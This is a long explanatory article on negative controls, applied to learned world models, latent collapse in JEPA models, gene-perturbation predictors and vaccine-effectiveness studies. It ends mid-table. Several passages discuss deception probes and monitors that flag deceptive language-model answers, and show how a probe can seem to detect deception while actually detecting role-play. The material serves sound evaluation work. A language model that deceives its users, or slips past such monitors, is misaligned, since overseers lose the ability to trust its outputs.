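# Negative controls for learned world models and safety probes

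## How a model can score well and know nothing useful

A negative control is a test in which a claimed effect should be absent. For example, a laboratory that screens blood for a virus also runs its test on pure water. If the water comes back positive, the earlier positives can't be trusted. In machine learning, someone might claim that a model predicts well because it has learned how actions change the world, or that a classifier works because it has found deception inside a language model. A negative control removes the supposed source of the good score. The score should then fall, but sometimes it barely changes.

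### World models, latents and probes

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current state or observation and, usually, an action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as a function T̂(s, a) ≈ s′, where s is what a robot sees now, a is what it is about to do, and s′ is what it will see next. World models are appealing for planning because a robot with a good one can try out many action sequences inside the model and carry out only the best one.

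Camera images hold far more numbers than planning needs, so many world models compress them first. A neural network called an encoder turns each observation into a latent, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the model predicts the next latent from the current one. Some designs turn the latent back into an image and compare that image with the real one. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) skips this step. Its training error is the distance between the predicted latent and the latent the encoder produces from the real future or hidden observation, so the model doesn't have to predict details such as every leaf on a tree. In designs such as LeWorldModel, which train the encoder and predictor together, the encoder also helps set the predictor's target as it learns. DINO-WM, another JEPA-style model, uses a frozen, pretrained image encoder.

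A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts a property such as deception from a network's internal activations. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A deception probe with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one nine times in ten, while guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

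A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent to check whether a robot's proposed action is safe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their filter has a classifier that detects failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, and it uses the world model to identify the latents from which failure is unavoidable. When the robot is about to enter such a state, the filter replaces its action with a safer one.

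A learned simulator lets engineers test a robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) in scenes too dangerous or expensive to build. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model as the simulator. In a check against more than 1,600 real trials, the model ranked policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

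A deception monitor runs a probe on a language model's activations while the model works, and flags the answers that score high. Its designers hope the probe will detect deception that isn't apparent from the text.

### Three kinds of vacuous success

Vacuous success is a good score that the model would also get without the information or ability people credit it with. It happens in three ways, which require different tests.

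The model may ignore an input. Nam and colleagues show how easily this happens when the training data come from an expert at some task. In Push-T, a standard benchmark, an agent has to push a block into a target position, so whenever the expert is far from the block it heads towards the block. The state then gives away the action, and a model can predict the next frame from the state alone. In symbols, the training data show the model

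T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

which is the true dynamics T averaged over the actions that the expert π would take in state s. A predictor that fits this average fits the data, and it will also do well on fresh data from the same expert. It is no use to a planner, which has to ask about actions the expert would never have taken, and a safety filter on top of it would rate a reckless action and a careful one alike. When Nam and colleagues took a model trained on Push-T and gave it a task in which the agent must steer around the block, it did poorly, although every position and every movement was individually familiar.

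In the extreme case, the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, so the latent holds no information and predicting the next one is trivial. A partial loss is harder to notice, such as when the latent includes the position of the robot arm but not whether the bag is open. Prediction error in the latent space cannot reveal this loss, because the encoder discards the detail before the error is computed. Nakamura and colleagues concede a version of this problem in their own filter, which can guarantee avoiding failure only within the robot's representation of the world.

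A probe can also score well because the score measures a different property. Suppose that all the deceptive examples in a probe's training set come from role-play prompts and all the honest ones from encyclopedia questions. A probe that detects role-play will reach an AUROC near 1 and be mislabeled as a deception detector. Tests for the other two problems would not catch this, because the probe uses its input and the activations do hold information.

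### A worked example, and what to compare with

Take a dot that moves along a line. Across the data set its position x has variance 1. At each step an action a, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance whatever the position, moves the dot by 0.1, and random noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves it a little more:

x′ = x + 0.1a + ε

A perfect model predicts x + 0.1a. Its only error comes from the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. The best prediction for a model that ignores the action is x, because left and right pushes cancel on average. Its error comes from both the push and the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0125, five times as large.

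Researchers often report R² instead, the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for, which is 1 minus the error divided by that variance. The next position has variance 1 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 1.0125, so the perfect model gets an R² of 0.998 and the model that ignores the action gets 0.988. Most readers would call both excellent. Both scores are high because nearly all the variance in the dot's next position comes from its current position, and a model can account for that part without using the action.

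A skill score removes the free part. It compares the model's error with the error of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the model) / (error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means no error, 0 means the same error as the baseline, and a negative value means more error than the baseline. The natural baseline for the dot predicts that it stays where it is.

| Predictor | Squared error | R² | Skill against "nothing changes" |
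|---|---|---|---|
| Uses position and action | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| Ignores the action | 0.0125 | 0.988 | 0 |
| Always predicts the average position | 1.0125 | 0 | −80 |

The perfect model scores only 0.8 because the noise, which no model can predict, makes up a fifth of the baseline's error. A skill score is hard to interpret without knowing this maximum.

R² is also a skill score. Its baseline always predicts the mean of the training data, regardless of the input. That baseline is sensible for testing whether a model has learned anything at all, but it is very weak when the current state already determines most of the answer. The equivalent for classifiers is the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label. If 5% of a model's answers are deceptive, a monitor that always outputs "honest" is right 95% of the time, and a probe with 96% accuracy closes only one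 fifth of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. AUROC has the comparison built in, since a constant output scores 0.5.

Even the "nothing changes" baseline can be too weak. If the dot also drifts 0.3 to the right at every step, the baseline's error rises to 0.3² + 0.0125 = 0.1025. A model that has learned the drift but ignores the action still has an error of 0.0125, so its skill is 0.88, higher than the perfect model's skill without the drift. The baseline therefore needs access to everything the model has except the thing under test. For a test of whether a model uses actions, the right baseline is the best predictor without access to them.

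### Predicting what a gene does

Cell biology has a well-documented case. Biologists can use CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, then measure the activity of the other genes in each cell. They can't test every gene and pair of genes in every cell type, so a model that predicted the results would help them decide which experiments to run. It would be a kind of world model, with the untreated cell as the state, the gene perturbation as the action, and the gene activity afterwards as the outcome.

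Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models on this task in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which are large networks already trained on data from many cells. One data set covered the effects of increasing the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a human cancer cell line. The team trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured the distance between predicted and observed activity for the 1,000 most active genes.

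The seven models were compared with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that the cell looks the same as it did untreated. The additive baseline adds the effect of gene A alone to the effect of gene B alone, so it needs no data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

Adding the effects of two single perturbations cannot predict interactions, the more interesting cases in which a pair changes a gene's expression by clearly more or less than the sum. The team found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of pair and measured gene. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts "no change". In most of these interactions the pair has a smaller effect than the sum, so predicting no effect identifies some of them by default.

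The models did poorly because they made little or no use of the gene name they were given as input. For most genes, the predictions of three models (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) did not vary across perturbations, and those of two more varied much less than the real responses did. One pair of haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions of different models. Most of the models had predicted almost no change for these genes, despite strong individual effects, so the difference between the prediction and the sum of those effects looked like a strong predicted interaction.

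For single genes absent from the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat either the mean of the training responses or a simple linear model. A linear model that also used perturbation data from a second cell line did consistently beat everything else, so the task was possible and the data contained something to learn. The team also asked the original developers to check their code, and gave UCE and scBERT the true values of the perturbed genes, which, if anything, helped those two models.

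Some of these models had looked good before partly because they were compared with weak baselines. The linear baseline in scGPT's original evaluation appears to have predicted "no change" for any unseen gene. The way the models were scored also made them look better. Plain correlation between predicted and observed activity is typically very close to 1 (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*), for much the same reason that the dot's R² was 0.988. Subtracting the untreated cell first is an improvement, but many perturbations change cells in some of the same ways, and the mean captures those shared changes. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2026) found on ten data sets that simple averages did about as well as three established models.

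The most serious objection also concerns the measures, but it favors the deep-learning models. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue that some common measures, including squared error, often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. They checked 13 measures on 14 data sets, using both negative controls and positive controls, which are predictions that ought to score well. On the measures that passed, deep-learning models beat the mean, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

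There is independent support for the complaint about squared error. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, took an actual repeat measurement of each perturbation and blended it with the average response over all perturbations, giving the repeat a weight a between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the blend is

(1 − a)²‖s‖² + a²V_q + V_y,

where s is the part of the true response that is specific to this perturbation, V_q is the noise in the repeat and V_y the noise in the measurement that does the scoring. The error is smallest at a = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + V_q), so the noisier the data, the more it pays to predict the average. On one cell line, K562, the best weight was 0.2. A prediction that was four-fifths average beat a real repeat of the experiment. Correlation, meanwhile, kept improving as the weight of the repeat went up.

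Other measures fail in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues shuffled the predicted values among the genes, which assigned the right amounts of change to the wrong genes. Two measures of the distance between distributions of values stayed exactly the same, so a model could score perfectly on both without predicting a single gene correctly.

More than 1,200 teams submitted results to a public contest in 2025, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules did not penalise scores below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the organisers increased the number of measures to six for 2026 and asked for predictions in cell lines for which entrants had seen no perturbation data. A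 laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), but that score is hard to interpret without a baseline's score for comparison.

Larger comparisons in 2026 have been more favorable to the models. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models, including some from their own company, GenBio AI. They too saw no clear benefit on the gene-pair data set from the 2025 study. On a larger data set, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models did no better than simple baselines, but others did much better. The best result on K562 closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated limit set by experimental error, a skill score that accounts for the noise ceiling. The method behind it combined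 a description of each gene, based on known interactions between genes and proteins, with a very simple rule that predicts from the most similar genes in the training data.

The same team also got an unfavorable result from a control on a different task, predicting known perturbations in cell lines with little or no data. Their network matched or beat a published model in three of six comparisons. But when they replaced the learned descriptions of the perturbations with arbitrary labels, performance hardly changed on most measures, so the descriptions contributed little to it.

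Huang and colleagues used descriptions based on protein sequences and got a much smaller gain. On the cell line RPE1, their best method predicted the right direction of change for 2.31 more genes per 100 than the mean baseline did (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), and on K562 it gave no detectable gain. This need not contradict the 77%, because the two teams used different gene sets and measures, and Cole and colleagues also found that protein sequences did worse than known interactions. The failure that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported looks solid for the models and data they tested, but the broader conclusion that no model can beat the mean no longer holds.

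## Choosing a control: the rules from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have detailed rules for choosing negative controls because they often work from medical records and can't run an experiment. People who take a drug differ from people who don't in age, income, habits and health, and any of these differences can look like an effect of the drug. A factor that influences both who takes the drug and what happens to them afterwards is a confounder. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured confounders.

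Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient, or measure something the ingredient can't affect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives a step-by-step guide to doing the same with records.

### Two kinds of control and two conditions

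Epidemiologists typically study whether an exposure, such as a vaccine, changes an outcome, such as death. A negative-control outcome is a substitute outcome that the exposure can't affect. A negative-control exposure is a substitute exposure that can't affect the outcome.

For example, researchers who suspect that smoking in pregnancy harms the child often run the same analysis on the father's smoking. Very little of his smoke reaches the fetus, but his smoking tends to go with the same income, diet and neighborhood as the mother's. If his smoking predicts the child's problems as strongly as hers does, the family's circumstances are a better explanation than exposure to smoke in the womb. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) lists many studies that compare parents in this way.

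Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions for a valid control:

1. It has no causal link to the variable of interest. The exposure doesn't affect the control outcome, or the control exposure doesn't affect the outcome.
2. It has the same sources of bias as the variable it replaces.

Under the first condition, any association with the control must be false. The second condition makes that false association informative about the main result. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for every patient and uses heads or tails as the control exposure. The coin meets the first condition, since it can't affect anyone's health. But wealth and frailty don't affect the coin, so this control won't reveal how they distort the real comparison, however large the distortion is.

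### The flu vaccine that worked before the flu arrived

Many studies had reported that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested this in 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed over eight years. As a control, they used deaths before the flu season, when a vaccine can't prevent many deaths because there is hardly any flu around. If the vaccine explained the difference, the two groups should have died at about the same rate in that period.

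The relative risk below is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people, so 1 means no difference. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of a hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
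| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The apparent benefit was largest when there was almost nothing for the vaccine to prevent, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues concluded that this bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records moved every estimate further from 1 instead of correcting the bias.

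Death before the season is an unusually good control. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that when the control is the main outcome in a period without a plausible effect, both are sure to be detected in the same way. But the bias faded over the year, so the figure from before the season overstates how much of it remained by winter. A rough correction is to assume that the bias faded at a steady rate and take the geometric mean of the figures before and after the season, which gives √(0.39 × 0.74) ≈ 0.54 for deaths and √(0.72 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83 for pneumonia. The observed figures were 0.56 and 0.82, so on this assumption the bias alone would produce almost exactly these results, although the confidence intervals also allow a modest real effect.

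Other researchers found a modest effect. Kaiser Permanente's *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations* covers about 68,000 hospital stays for pneumonia from 1997 to 2008 among Kaiser members in Northern California aged 50 and over. Vaccinated people again had fewer of these stays before flu season, but the gap widened when flu arrived. The researchers estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of hospital stays for pneumonia and flu in people aged 65 and over (95% interval 3.3 to 13.5). They found no significant effect on hospital stays for injuries, which a flu vaccine has no obvious way to prevent. So the failed control was a reason to distrust the large estimates, but not to conclude that the vaccine was useless.

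### The same bias in COVID-19 studies

*Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* (Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in Qatar, with much tighter matching. It paired each of 812,583 people who had received two vaccine doses with an unvaccinated person who had the same sex, ten-year age group, nationality, chronic illnesses and history of infection.

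The control outcome was death from anything except COVID-19. The hazard ratio is the death rate in the vaccinated group divided by the rate in the unvaccinated group. In the first six months it was 0.35 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.46). Matching on recorded illnesses hadn't removed the bias. After six months the ratio was 1.52 (1.19 to 1.94), so the death rate was higher in the vaccinated group. Chemaitelly and colleagues suggest that the sickest people had often gone without the vaccine and died early, leaving a healthier unvaccinated group. People with conditions such as diabetes may also have been especially keen to get vaccinated.

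Deaths from all causes do not strictly meet the first condition, because the vaccine prevents some of them. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) checks how much this matters in elderly people. Leaving out the 519 people hospitalized with COVID-19 hardly changed the result. The hazard ratio was 0.45 overall and 0.36 in the first 90 days.

In the Qatar study, the vaccinated group had 29 severe, critical or fatal cases of COVID-19 and the unvaccinated group had 630, for an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.04. The failed control allows a rough correction. If the bias lowered the rate of severe COVID-19 by the same factor as it lowered other deaths in the worst period (0.35), the corrected ratio would be 0.04 / 0.35 ≈ 0.11, an effectiveness of about 89% instead of 96%. The size of the bias may differ between the two outcomes, and Chemaitelly and colleagues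 say its effect on their estimates is uncertain. But the vaccine's apparent effect on severe COVID-19 was far larger than the false effect on the control, whereas in the flu study the false effect was larger.

### The steps

The first step in the guide by Bots and colleagues is to name the bias. In the flu case, that would be that healthier people choose vaccination, so vaccinated people will die less often from all causes. They recommend drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and writing down the expected direction of the bias, to make clear which mechanism the control is testing.

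The next step is to list candidates with no causal link to the variable of interest. These can come from subject knowledge, earlier studies, published lists or an automated literature search, ideally with a person checking the results. The standard for drug side effects is demanding. The product label and textbooks shouldn't mention the side effect, and trials and large observational studies should have looked for it without finding it. There should also be no convincing case reports, no similar pairs of drug and side effect, and no animal evidence of a link.

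The third step is to check whether each candidate shares the bias. The overlap is rarely complete, so researchers have to decide beforehand whether the control must share every confounder or only the main ones, and whether the confounders must affect it by the same amount or only in the same direction. A control also has to be common enough in the data, since a rare event gives an estimate too imprecise to be much use.

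Researchers should then decide what will count as a null result before they see the result. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* (2026) compared 65,800 people who had received a shingles vaccine with 263,200 who hadn't, and added a combined control outcome after the fact. The hazard ratio for the control was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.998. Without a threshold set in advance, readers can call this a pass because 6% is a small difference or a failure because the interval excludes 1, depending on which they prefer.

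The researchers then repeat the main analysis, changing only the variable that the control replaces. Finally, they report why they chose the control, which bias it was meant to detect, and why they believe the control shares that bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias and only 4.3%, or about eight papers, explained why the control should share it.

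More controls may not always be better. If their results disagree, averaging them can give zero and hide the bias that the individual results suggest. One suggestion is to rank the controls, before running any of them, by how well they meet the conditions. With dozens of controls, researchers can also use the spread of the results to recalibrate their p-values.

### How a control can mislead

A little arithmetic shows how a control can look clean when the main result is badly wrong. Suppose vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ by an amount k₁ in frailty and k₂ in chronic illness, and that nobody has measured either. Each unit of these adds γ₁ and γ₂ to the main outcome, and δ₁ and δ₂ to the control outcome. If the effects simply add up, the false differences between the groups are

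main outcome: γ₁k₁ + γ₂k₂

control outcome: δ₁k₁ + δ₂k₂

Suppose vaccinated people are less frail (k₁ = −0.3) but have more chronic illness (k₂ = +0.3), and both factors affect the control outcome equally (δ₁ = δ₂ = 1). The control result is then exactly zero. But if frailty affects the main outcome twice as much as chronic illness does (γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 1), the main result still contains a false benefit of 0.3.

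In Qatar, Chemaitelly and colleagues compared people who had a COVID-19 booster with people who had only two doses, using deaths from other causes as a negative control. Over the whole study, the hazard ratio for these deaths was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.07. The interval includes 1, so the control passed by the usual standard. But the ratio was 0.31 in the first six months and 1.37 afterwards, and these differences partly canceled in the overall result. The researchers found this only because they split the results by time.

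The control can also have a different bias from the main outcome. Núñez and Matthews describe a study in which people who took statins had more diagnoses of diabetes, perhaps partly because people on a new drug see their doctor more often and so get tested more often. The study's control outcome was peptic ulcer. But people usually get an ulcer diagnosis because they are in pain, whereas routine tests often find diabetes in people without symptoms. Extra testing could therefore raise diabetes diagnoses and leave ulcer diagnoses nearly unchanged. A worse example they give is a study of high blood potassium, which also shows up mainly in blood tests. Its control was bone fractures, which people notice without any test. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory value, such as cholesterol, that doctors would often check in the same patients.

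A French study may have had a milder form of this problem. In *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults*, Semenzato, Le Vu and colleagues (2025) followed 28 million people aged 18 to 59 and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.75 in the vaccinated group. Leaving out hospital deaths from COVID-19 barely changed the ratio (0.76), so direct protection against COVID-19 can't explain much of the gap. They used hospital stays for injuries as control outcomes, partly to detect differences in risky behavior. Correcting for these raised the ratio only to between 0.80 and 0.83, and they accept that confounding may remain. Injuries are probably a poor guide to who was already ill or had worse medical care.

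Measurement error in the control can also hide a bias. Sanderson and colleagues simulated an exposure and a control exposure, neither of which affected the outcome, and a hidden confounder that affected all three. When they recorded both exposures correctly, each had a false effect of 0.140, so the control revealed the bias. When they recorded the control wrongly for 10% of people, its false effect fell to 0.093. At 50%, the recorded control was random and its false effect was zero. The main exposure still had a false effect of 0.140, which the control now wrongly suggested was real. This can easily happen in comparisons of parents, because researchers often ask the mother about the father's habits, and she is likely to remember her own more accurately.

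Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that no finite amount of data can prove that an association is exactly zero. Even a very large study cannot rule out a large bias in the main result, because the control may have only a small one. In the formulas above, this happens when the δs are much smaller than the γs. They also warn that a control can fail because of a problem of its own, such as missing data, even though the main comparison is sound.

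A clean control therefore makes one kind of bias less likely, but it doesn't prove that there is no bias. How much less likely depends on how much of that bias the control shares and how precisely the researchers measured the control. Negative controls can also be poor at detecting errors that shrink a real effect, and Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls for those.

### Applying the rules to models

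| Rule | Flu vaccine study | Test of a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and outcome | Vaccination; death in the flu season | The action; the next observation |
| Negative-control exposure | A vaccine against an unrelated disease | A shuffled action, taken from another episode |
| Negative-control outcome | Death before the flu season | A target the action can't reach, such as traffic outside the window |
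| Same sources of bias | Same people, records and adjustments | Same data, architecture, tuning and scoring code |
| Null fixed in advance | How close to 1 the relative risk must be | How small a change in the score counts as no change |

Shuffling the actions given to a world model should make its predictions worse, so an unchanged score is a warning sign. A second control uses traffic outside the window as the target, which the real action should help predict no better than a shuffled one. If the real action does help more, it carries some other information, such as how far into the episode the robot is. For a probe, the simplest negative-control outcome is a set of randomly assigned labels. Researchers also test other predictive algorithms on targets that those algorithms shouldn't be able to predict.

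"Same tuning" is easy to neglect when the control involves training a second model. Suppose a team tunes a model on real actions for a month, then trains another on shuffled actions with the default settings. The first model will probably score higher even if the actions are useless. This resembles the badly recorded control exposure in the simulation by Sanderson and colleagues, because in both cases a weak control makes the main result look better than it is.

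The analogy is weakest for the shuffled action, which resembles the coin toss. In epidemiology, a good control exposure remains associated with the confounders. In expert data such as Push-T, the state is a confounder because it influences both the expert's action and what happens next. Taking an action from a random episode removes its association with the state as well as with the outcome. This still tests whether the model uses the action at all. But if the predictions get worse, the model may have learned what the action does, or it may have been using the action as a clue about the state. An action from another episode in a similar state would be closer to what Lipsitch and colleagues had in mind.

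The first condition can also be harder to check. Drug researchers can consult decades of trials and case reports, while a team with a new robot data set may have nothing comparable. A network can pick up any regularity in its data, including ones nobody thought of. For example, the robot arm can't move the traffic, but it might cast a shadow on the window or make the camera adjust its exposure.

In other ways the models are much easier to work with. Each flu season happens once, and nobody can be both vaccinated and unvaccinated in it. An engineer can train the same network twice on the same data, with the same random seed, and change only the actions. Epidemiologists have to assume that a control shares the bias they care about, which they can't fully test, but an engineer can build much of that sharing into the experiment. In a simulator, the engineer can also restore one exact state several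 times and run a different action from it each time, which is called a same-state fork. Repeated runs reduce random error, and planting a known effect in the data provides a positive control.

Because tests are easy to rerun, a team can try ten controls and report only the one that passed, so choosing the control and the threshold in advance matters even more here than in epidemiology. Reruns also don't help with a flaw that every run shares. If the gripper has already started to turn in the frame the model receives, the model can infer the action from the image, and shuffling the action will seem to make no difference however many times the team repeats the test.

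## Checking that the latent has not collapsed

Collapse is a flaw that every training run can share, and the training loss gives no warning of it. A JEPA's loss is typically a squared distance:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

The prediction error is ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖², where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector z₀, and the predictor returns z₀ whenever it receives z₀, the error is ‖z₀ − z₀‖² = 0 for every observation and action. A squared distance can't be negative, so no informative model can beat this score. Huang (2026) points out in *SJEPA* that a predictor that copies its input is enough to achieve this, and that z₀ can be any vector.

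The loss can also fall without any change in what the latent contains. In the earlier example of a dot on a line, a perfect model had an error of 0.0025. If the encoder outputs 0.01x instead of x, the error drops by a factor of 10,000, to 0.00000025. Dividing the error by the variance of the latent corrects for the scale, but an encoder still gets a lower relative error if it drops whatever is hard to predict, such as a pedestrian who might step into the road.

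Designers can prevent collapse by stopping the loss from adjusting the target directly, computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or adding a regularizer, here an extra loss term that penalizes latents with too little variation. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, studied how a simplified linear JEPA escapes the collapsed state early in training. Each direction in the latent has a growth term and a decay term, and the direction grows only if the growth term is larger. The number of directions that grow limits the rank of the resulting latent, so a model can escape complete collapse and still lose most of its directions.

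### A model with almost no prediction error

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, give an extreme example. LeWorldModel has a regularizer that pushes its latents towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Without this term, the error when predicting five model steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002 on all four tasks. The planner, which looks for actions whose predicted latent is close to the latent of the goal, did much worse:

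| Task | Success with the regularizer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, so each has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The drops are still larger than chance would easily explain. It is unclear why a collapsed model still succeeded in almost half of the Cube episodes. Some information may have survived at a tiny scale, or nearly arbitrary actions may often be enough to succeed. Knowing the success rate of random actions would help distinguish these explanations.

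A deliberately collapsed model like this one is also a good positive control. If a team's collapse checks don't flag it, they are unlikely to flag a subtler case.

### Standard deviation, rank and a probe

The quickest check is to measure the standard deviation of each latent coordinate over a varied set of held-out observations. If every value is close to zero compared with those of a model that hasn't collapsed, the latent is nearly constant. But a latent can pass this check and still contain very little information. For example, if all 192 coordinates are copies of the dot's position, each has a normal standard deviation, but the latent contains only one number.

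Effective rank detects this kind of redundancy. To compute it, subtract the mean latent, find the directions in which the latents vary (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), and divide the variance along each direction by the total. These shares p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. There are two common ways to turn them into a rank:

entropy form: exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio: 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The participation ratio and the exponential of the entropy both equal k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. If four directions have variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.0295 + 3 × 0.0461 = 0.168, and exp(0.168) ≈ 1.18. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.9409 + 0.0003) ≈ 1.06. Counting the nonzero directions would give 4.

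Some papers, including *Drive vs. Decay*, apply the entropy form to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. This gives more weight to the small directions:

| Variance shares | Entropy form | Participation ratio | Entropy form on singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.58 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 2.23 |

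The same latent can therefore have a rank of 1.06 or 2.23 depending on the formula, so a reported rank means little without its formula. No single threshold works for every environment, because a rank of 1 is enough for the dot on a line but a rank of 20 may be too low for a kitchen.

Partial collapse can improve the results of a prediction test. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA Policy*, trained a robot policy to predict both an expert's actions and the latent of a future image. When they removed the loss on the actions, the latent's effective rank fell from 181 to 24, out of a possible 384. However, the policy's accuracy at using its prediction to pick out the right future latent from 256 candidates rose from 52.5% to 97.6%, probably because the simpler latent was easier to predict. This comparison covers only one task and one seed, but it shows that a retrieval test on the model's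 own latents isn't enough to rule out collapse, because it can only test distinctions that the encoder has preserved.

A probe can check which known state variables the latent encodes. In a simulator, an engineer can record the true position, angle and speed of each object, fit a linear regression that predicts them from the latent, and test it on held-out episodes. The data should be split by episode because neighboring frames are almost identical. Each variable needs its own score, since a good average over ten variables can hide one that is missing. Like any probe, this one also needs controls.

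Good prediction doesn't guarantee that the latent represents the true state variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) show in *I Act Therefore I Am* that even a latent with all the information relevant to prediction may mix these variables together. They prove that a suitable objective can separate them under certain conditions, including that different actions change the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. Mixing isn't always a problem, since a regression on all the coordinates can undo a linear mixture. Missing information is worse. In a study of deformable objects, neither low error nor high rank guaranteed that the latent had physical content.

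Even a latent that hasn't collapsed may be hard to plan with. Min and colleagues replaced each predicted outcome in healthy models with the latent of the real outcome, to eliminate prediction error. On Cube, the distance between this latent and the goal's latent was still a poor guide to the block's physical distance from its goal in all five model families they tested.

### A good probe score and no retrieval

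*When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (Rabby and Auer, 2026) describes a model that passed both of the usual checks, a linear probe and effective rank, but was useless for its purpose. Rabby and Auer turned 57,903 scientific papers into small graphs, with nodes for each paper's claims, method, results, evidence and implications. A frozen language model converted each node's text into a vector. The Graph-JEPA then had to predict the latent of one hidden part (the claims, the method or the result) from the rest of the paper.

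A linear probe on the latents identified which of 488 research fields a paper belonged to with 87.1% accuracy. Always guessing the most common field would have been right less than 5% of the time. The effective rank of the node latents was between 18 and 47, out of a possible 128.

The retrieval test used the model for what it was trained to do. For each of 4,000 papers, Rabby and Auer took the predicted latent of the hidden part and ranked the corresponding parts of all 57,903 papers by their similarity to it. If r is the rank of the right answer and N is the number of candidates, the score in bits is

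bits = (1/N) log₂(N!) − average of log₂ r

The first term is the average of log₂ r under random ranking, so guessing scores exactly 0 on average. With four candidates, for example, this average is (log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 4) / 4 ≈ 1.15. A model that always ranks the right answer first then scores 1.15 bits, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.15. Each halving of the rank adds one bit. With 57,903 candidates the maximum is 14.379 bits, and the Graph-JEPA scored 0.00.

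A score of zero could also mean that the task is impossible or that the scoring code is broken. Three positive controls make both explanations unlikely. They used the same method of hiding parts and the same scoring, on a slightly larger set of 58,145 papers with a maximum of 14.385 bits.

| System | Bits recovered | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
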